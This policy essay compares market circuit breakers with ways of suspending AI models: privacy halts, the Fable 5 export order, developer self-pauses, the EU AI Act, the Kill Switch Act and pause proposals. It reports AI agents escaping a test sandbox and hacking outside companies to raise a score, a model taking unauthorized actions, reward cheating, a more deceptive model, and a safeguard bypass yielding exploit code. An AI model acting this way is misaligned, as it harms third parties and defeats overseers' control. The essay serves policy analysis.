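*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without such a halt. In the model, investors don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell, so they sell as the trigger approaches, and prices swing more and more sharply. The paper also examines trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. Volatility rose at an accelerating rate as the market neared a trigger. But steep falls tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the trigger contributed.

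On January 4, 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both triggers that day, and again on January 7. The second time, the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m., according to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. When trading resumed 15 minutes later, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed at 9:59.

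The Chinese regulator suspended the system that evening. It blamed a magnet effect for accelerating the falls, but said the halts were not the main cause of the slump. Investors had other reasons to sell, as the currency had just dropped to a five-year low and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

Later research supports the regulator's explanation. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, used high-frequency data and found a magnet effect in both the index and individual shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed its adjustment to a new price. Both studies rely on the same two days, but the design was clearly poor. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016)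 thought the triggers were too low and too close together, the same two problems the United States had found in 1997. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day.

The evidence from the United States is weaker. The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On each of the four days, the index fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%. On another day, it fell about 6% and then stopped falling. The data were too few to assess the 20% trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

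Both groups represent exchanges, which wrote and run these rules, and four halts are a small sample. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after a single second, so investors had hardly any time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The results are a stronger argument against tightening the US triggers than against the existence of the magnet effect.

The exchange federation's study also suggests a drawback to wider halts. The traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

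Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that triggers for trading halts should be set according to how volatile a market normally is. South Korea halts trading for 20 minutes after falls of 8% and 15%, and closes the market after a fall of 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The 8% halt took effect on July 28, 2026, and again the next day, for the eighth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported another on November 6. Halts this frequent are probably responding to ordinary, if large, price swings, so South Korea may need to reconsider its triggers.

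The chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix drove much of the fall on July 28, yet the halt stopped trading in every share on the main market. Pausing only those two might not have been enough, because a separate index of smaller companies was also down by more than 6%. But officials can't tell from the main index alone whether buyers have disappeared across the market or a few large companies have lost value for good reason. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, and saw no obvious signs of this before the American halts of March 2020. A fall in price is only a proxy for a shortage of buyers, as water depth was a proxy for the type of blowout preventer in the drilling halt.

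## How can a single AI model be suspended?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer within hours. Stopping one model is therefore easier than grounding an airliner, as long as nobody else has a copy. Governments have ordered several such halts since 2023, mostly under laws written for other purposes. The early ones concerned privacy or illegal images. In 2026, a government for the first time stopped a model because it thought the model's abilities were dangerous.

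### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. This effectively suspended ChatGPT, which can't answer a question without processing what the user types. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, hadn't told people it was doing so, and didn't check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy the next day.

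In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the suspension. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, give them a way to correct or delete false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. The conditions were specific, and OpenAI could meet most of them without changing the model. When the company said it couldn't yet make the model correct its mistakes about people, the Garante accepted deletion instead. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks.

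The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. In an early version of their work, the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. In a later version, which covered many more programmers, experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks without ChatGPT, but inexperienced ones briefly did better.

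In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date and no list of conditions, and opened an investigation. Such a list would have been hard to write for a company that denied the regulator had any authority over it.

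DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator, and the halt there was narrower. On February 15, 2025, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app, but people who already had it could keep using it. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

### Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. xAI then restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January after the company gave assurances. Indonesia restored it on February 1 but warned that it would block Grok again if the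 images came back.

The harm came from one feature, image editing, so the natural step would have been to suspend only that feature. But a government with no power over a foreign company can usually only tell internet providers to block the whole service. Even then, users can easily get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

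The United States issued the first order to stop a model over its capabilities. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both, wherever they were. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

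The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

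The Commerce Department used an export control tool meant for shipments of goods such as advanced chips. The tool, an "is informed" letter, privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly but had never sent one this broad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also calls the order unprecedented.

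The law probably doesn't reach this far. A foreigner who reads a model's weights has received the technology, but an ordinary user only sends a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The essay also notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from everywhere. Rozenshtein finds the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but he too doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

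The halt ended on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the halt the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised the government early access to future models and more computing power for testing. The letter lifting the order, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), states that a license is "no longer required".

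| Halt | Ground | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Use of personal data, no age checks | Four weeks | Privacy notices, rights to object, an age question |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Inadequate answers about personal data | No end date | No conditions set |
| DeepSeek downloads in South Korea, 2025 | Data sent abroad without consent | Ten weeks | A revised privacy policy |
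| Grok in three Asian countries, 2026 | Sexualized images of real people | About one to three weeks | Limits on image editing and assurances from xAI |
| Fable 5 worldwide, 2026 | A way around its safeguards | 18 days | A new classifier and government tests |

### Was it right to stop only one company's models?

Anthropic tried the exploit from the Amazon report on eight other models. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, suspending Fable did not keep this ability from attackers, who could switch to another model. Anthropic warned that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to everyone.

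The government could have had a better reason for singling out Fable. According to Anthropic, the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability. If someone gets past them once, even for something trivial, officials have some reason to fear that others will get further. On this view, the demonstration mattered as evidence about the safeguards, and no other company's safeguards were restricting so strong an ability. A suspension of a few days to check them would have been reasonable. An 18-day suspension with no published reasons and no stated condition for lifting it is much harder to justify.

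The order was also too broad. It applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It included Mythos 5 as well, although a weakness in Fable's safeguards was little evidence of a problem with a model that only selected partners could use. The government seems to have agreed, since it restored some US organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26, four days before it released Fable.

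*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request can narrow a release without a formal order, but a court then has nothing to review.

### When developers stop themselves

Developers can also halt unreleased work. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

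OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several halts that differed in scope. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided one workload at a time what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

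Those safeguards include a rule for future halts. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles a stock exchange's circuit breaker, except that the people who apply it work for the company that the pause delays. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored, so the company will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

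Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating, which suggests a shared cause. Other developers train their models in much the same way, but neither company could make a competitor stop.

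OpenAI resumed training too early. Kahn (2026) reported in late September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that agents had again got out of a secure test environment, despite the upgrades since July. OpenAI itself had set the condition for resuming and judged when it had met it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

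The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Shelving it was closer to refusing approval than to suspending a product, since nobody outside the company had begun to rely on it. Users also lost little, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

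### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power designed for suspending a single AI model. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model out of use for people who already have it.

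The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer who ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding instead of making a request. This gives the Commission a milder option than suspension, one that the US government lacked in June.

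The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities also have powers over AI systems, the products companies build on models, so a country could stop a dangerous application while the model it uses stays on the market.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that the developer hasn't yet put on the market. If agents escaped during a test in Europe, the Commission could examine the company's released models, but it would have trouble using this power to stop the experiment.

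### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would replace improvised orders with a dedicated power for the secretary of homeland security to order a company to shut down a model. The secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January.

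The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A high-end Nvidia H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take around 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. According to Kaplan's December post for Anthropic, most of the company's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, so some of them could fall below the threshold, and more would if chips became cheaper. However, a model's "development" might include failed experiments as well as the final training run, which would raise the cost counted. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct some of these problems.

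The bill covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. This exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt, as would anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

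Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, which is a much narrower halt than any drug regulator can order. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

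### What would trigger an order

The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
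- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The thresholds are inconsistent. Unintended behavior that kills nine people and costs $90 million would not count under the second heading, but any unintended goal could count under the fourth, however trivial the result. Models that cheat on tasks pursue such goals often. To avoid suspending a model over a trivial incident, officials would have to rely on a separate requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

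The power applies to "the covered entity at issue", so it is designed to suspend individual products. The secretary could not suspend a competitor's model with the same fault until that model caused an incident of its own. The listed actions do not include stopping training. The list begins with "may include", so the secretary could still try to order a training halt, but a court might well decide that Congress meant to leave it out. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would pause advanced development.

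A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't limit how long a suspension can last or say what would end it, and it doesn't require the secretary to set either term. Unlike a company under a clinical hold, a company that fixed the fault in the third month would have no application to file and no deadline for a reply.

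Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. This would be ruinous for a company that takes in $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day. A company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order. The rules also don't count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would give a company whose off switch failed in an emergency a month to repair it without a fine.

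Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Lieu and Moran's bill settles who would use a kill switch, but it is much vaguer about when, and it has no provision for when to turn a model back on.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) names the Hugging Face breach and the suspension of Fable and Mythos as incidents whose problems the bill would address. Neither incident is likely to qualify.

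Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. The government's best reply would be that the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still running because the agents were still trying to raise their score.

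It also matters which model was responsible. Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to an unreleased model. Nolan writes of several models, which would explain the difference. The bill applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others. If this means AI systems of that size in general, OpenAI is covered because it sells some. If it means the particular model, the bill doesn't apply to OpenAI for an unreleased one.

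If the secretary had won both arguments, cutting off customers would still have achieved nothing, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. An order to stop running the model would have worked, and OpenAI had already done something similar itself. The secretary might also have learned of the incident late, since companies would have 15 days to report one.

The exclusion for testing is sensible because developers should try to provoke dangerous behavior in a sealed environment, and they would do so less if every success could get their product shut down. But that reason no longer applies once a test harms an outsider. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may be why its wording fits the breach so badly. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts outside its test environment.

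The Fable case is further from the bill's terms because the Amazon researchers had found a weakness before anyone used it to do harm, and because a user who tricks a model into helping is different from a model that pursues its own goal. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill as granting a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk, but under the bill's text, officials would mostly have to wait until the risk had turned into an incident.

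### Blocking a model before it causes harm

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different trigger days before the government stopped his company's models. He wants the United States to regulate advanced AI somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft. An outside party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

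This would let officials act on a model's capabilities before any incident. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. Anthropic made the same point after the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, clear process based on technical facts. The principle is sound, although a company under suspension has an obvious interest in stating it.

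The comparison with aviation is imperfect because AI has no equivalent of the detailed requirements that engineers test an aircraft against before the FAA certifies it. Engineers know fairly well how much load a wing should bear. In June the government and Anthropic couldn't agree on how serious one bypass was, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had no common scale for the severity of such techniques. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Without a scale like this, officials who can block unacceptable risks will have to decide case by case what is unacceptable.

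In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was more cautious than Amodei's essay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside testers would not need a license, whereas Amodei had suggested that the government either do the testing itself or authorize and inspect the testers. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the part that would override some state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

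Much would depend on how judges interpreted "imminent". The judge in the phenformin case required only that serious harm was likely before the ordinary process could finish. On that reading, a model that could help people make biological weapons might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. But the health secretary suspended phenformin first and defended the decision in court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, and the model might stay available in the meantime. That would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would also protect a company whose model really was dangerous.

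Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for proportionate remedies and a standard way of evaluating risks. That seems a better way to prevent a repeat of what happened in June than requiring stronger evidence for every order. A judge could allow a two-day restriction on limited evidence and require much more before a permanent one.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

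All of these powers work through a company, so an order to a developer doesn't affect copies of weights that it has already published. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model before Italy acted against its chatbot. Microsoft was already offering R1 from its own servers, and people could run smaller versions at home. This hardly mattered for privacy, because those copies sent nothing to DeepSeek. But the Italian order would have been nearly useless if the danger had been in the model itself.

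A recall would also help little, since users can keep copies of the files. Officials could ask hosting companies to remove the files, which would stop most businesses and casual users, but determined attackers would already have copies. Officials' last good chance to stop a published model is therefore before its release. The Kill Switch Act mostly doesn't address published models. It requires the secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers distribute their weights, but it probably doesn't cover a developer who publishes files without running a service.

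Suspending a model is also less effective when a model with published weights can do the same things. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose weights are published, could reproduce what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. That may be too sweeping for the very best models, which published models still trail by some months. A few months can be useful for repairing vulnerable software, but a suspension no longer protects anyone once published models catch up.

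Stolen weights pose the same problem, except that the thief won't announce the theft. Amodei's proposal includes strong security standards for this reason. A thief can also copy part of a model's ability without taking the weights, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A suspension prevents further distillation but doesn't undo what has already been copied.

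Models that a company uses only internally are easier to reach physically, because they run in known data centers, but the law often doesn't cover them. The EU's powers begin when a model is put on the market, and the Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer such systems to others. Amodei's proposal to block deployment would cover internal use only if lawmakers defined "deployment" broadly. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal work, so an order to stop offering the model would have left the dangerous copy running.

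### Services that depend on the model

When a government suspends a model, other companies' products that use it can stop working too. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and businesses also reach its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They got no warning in June. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a careful company has to test its product again when it switches to another one.

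Some of those users were working on the same problem that worried the government. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes critics who wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Mythos 5 existed mainly to help its partners find weaknesses before attackers did, and they couldn't use it for at least two weeks. Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded as a result, but any assessment of the halt should weigh this loss against whatever the halt prevented.

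The damage was smaller than it might have been because Anthropic's older models stayed available. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic now sends it to one of these models, Opus 4.8. But a lasting drawback is that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old one did.

In most emergencies, the obvious substitute is an earlier version of the model, if it doesn't share the fault. The Kill Switch Act lists both this option and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure among the things for the secretary to consider. It requires companies to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable" and sets no notice period. When the health secretary suspended phenformin, companies had 90 days to end general sales. A model that is attacking other computers can't be left running for 90 days, but one with a newly discovered weakness could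 often keep serving hospitals and power companies for a week while they moved to something else.

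## What would an industry-wide AI pause cover?

When a government suspends one company's model, competitors can keep training theirs. An AI development pause would stop every developer from creating models beyond a stated level, including models used only inside the company. No country has adopted one. Proposals published since 2023 differ on what should stop, where to set the limit and what would have to happen before work could resume.

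### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to last at least six months and to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing it if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

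The threshold was hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4, and developers can't be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on it. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini models, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Yet hardly any model clearly better than GPT-4 came out before October, so someone who looked only at releases could have thought the laboratories were complying.

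*What's in a Pause?*, an essay from a debate that September, argued that nobody could yet monitor a temporary pause, much less enforce one, and that companies could claim to observe a voluntary pause while carrying on as before and releasing their models slightly later. The essay instead urged countries to pass laws, effective in 2025, banning any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator, which still doesn't exist, had reviewed it.

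Another 2023 proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, called for a pause only when a model failed its developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. That developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work until they had suitable safety measures. This is closer to a class-wide halt than an industry-wide one, because it treats one model's failure as evidence about similar models.

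In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement.

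Nobody had built superintelligence, so the prohibition would take nothing away from current users. But the statement did not specify how to recognize a model that was about to become superintelligent, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

### The data center bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, would halt data center construction rather than AI training. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is leading the effort in the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

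A site can count as an AI data center under the bill because of its use or its equipment. The use test covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The equipment test covers any site with a power capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. The equipment test doesn't mention AI, so it would include a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. But an official could apply it from the engineering plans, without knowing what the site would run.

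A 20-megawatt data center is small by modern AI standards but can still support serious training. If each Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could run around 14,000 of them. Together they could do 10²⁶ operations in about seven months.

Nobody could start building, continue building or upgrade a site that met either test. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could train any model in them. The bill would therefore limit the growth of computing power but would not directly restrict new models.

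The moratorium would end only after Congress had enacted a list of protections and expressly terminated it. The government would have to approve AI products before release. Other laws would have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth, and keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Communities would get the power to reject a data center. Anyone could easily check whether Congress had ended the moratorium, but a developer could do nothing to meet these conditions. Several of them have little to do with whether AI is safe.

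The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which should make it harder for companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad. But probably no country has laws that match the whole list, so the ban would apply to allies as well as China. That would leave American companies few places to install new AI chips and make the bill much broader than its title suggests.

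### A ban and a pause in one bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development". Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

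The word "match" makes the ban much broader than the 2025 statement. Current models already match skilled people at many tasks in programming, mathematics and writing, so a court could decide that some of them are superintelligent in this sense. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers have already found deception in tests of their models. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but if officials read these definitions literally, the ban could affect models already in use more than the pause would.

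The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Developers would have to wait for officials to write a policy, as researchers did during the US halts on gain-of-function research, which lasted far longer than officials had planned. A deadline for the new department would reduce the risk of a similar delay, but would leave open what should happen if the department missed it.

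A company that broke the ban or the pause could face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. Penalties this severe need a clear threshold, but the summary doesn't define "advanced".

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling new models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Under these commitments, each company would decide for itself when its condition was met, whereas the bill would stop all of them at the same time.

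News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to act on any of this before the November elections. In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data center construction, and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wants a joint House and Senate committee modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946. Slotkin (2026) describes the proposed committee as the first step. It could help with the definitions, since a law would have to specify which models count as "the most advanced."

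### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is a draft international agreement, now known as Plan S, that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers could carry out runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates, so the agreement would ban training a new model with even a tenth as much computation. People could keep using existing models.

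MIRI's draft also requires anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 H100s to move those AI chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a group just under the limit could hardly break the training ban in secret. It could do 10²² operations in less than three weeks, but a model trained with so little computation would be far behind the frontier.

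The draft also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training methods. This part would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can write down new ideas without a data center. The halt has no fixed length and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who is covered | Threshold | What could continue | Duration and lifting condition |
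|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training | All AI laboratories | More powerful than GPT-4 | Other AI development | At least six months |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Superintelligence | All other AI | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Data center bill | Construction and upgrades | US data centers | AI "at scale", or power and equipment | Training in existing data centers | Until Congress enacts protections and ends it |
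| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | People and companies under US law | "Advanced" AI | Less advanced AI | Until a new department has rules and a review process |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Development and use of superintelligence | People and companies under US law | Matches humans broadly, or could disempower humanity | AI outside the definitions | Permanent |
| Slotkin's call | Advanced models, new data centers, chip sales to China | US developers, builders and chip sellers | "Most advanced" models, powerful chips | Less advanced models | Would start immediately |
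| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Countries that join | 10²⁴ operations | Existing models, small training runs | Until development no longer poses catastrophic risks |

### Pausing and pacing

Since the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies have talked more about pacing than pausing. A pause stops progress past some level, while pacing limits how fast it happens. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

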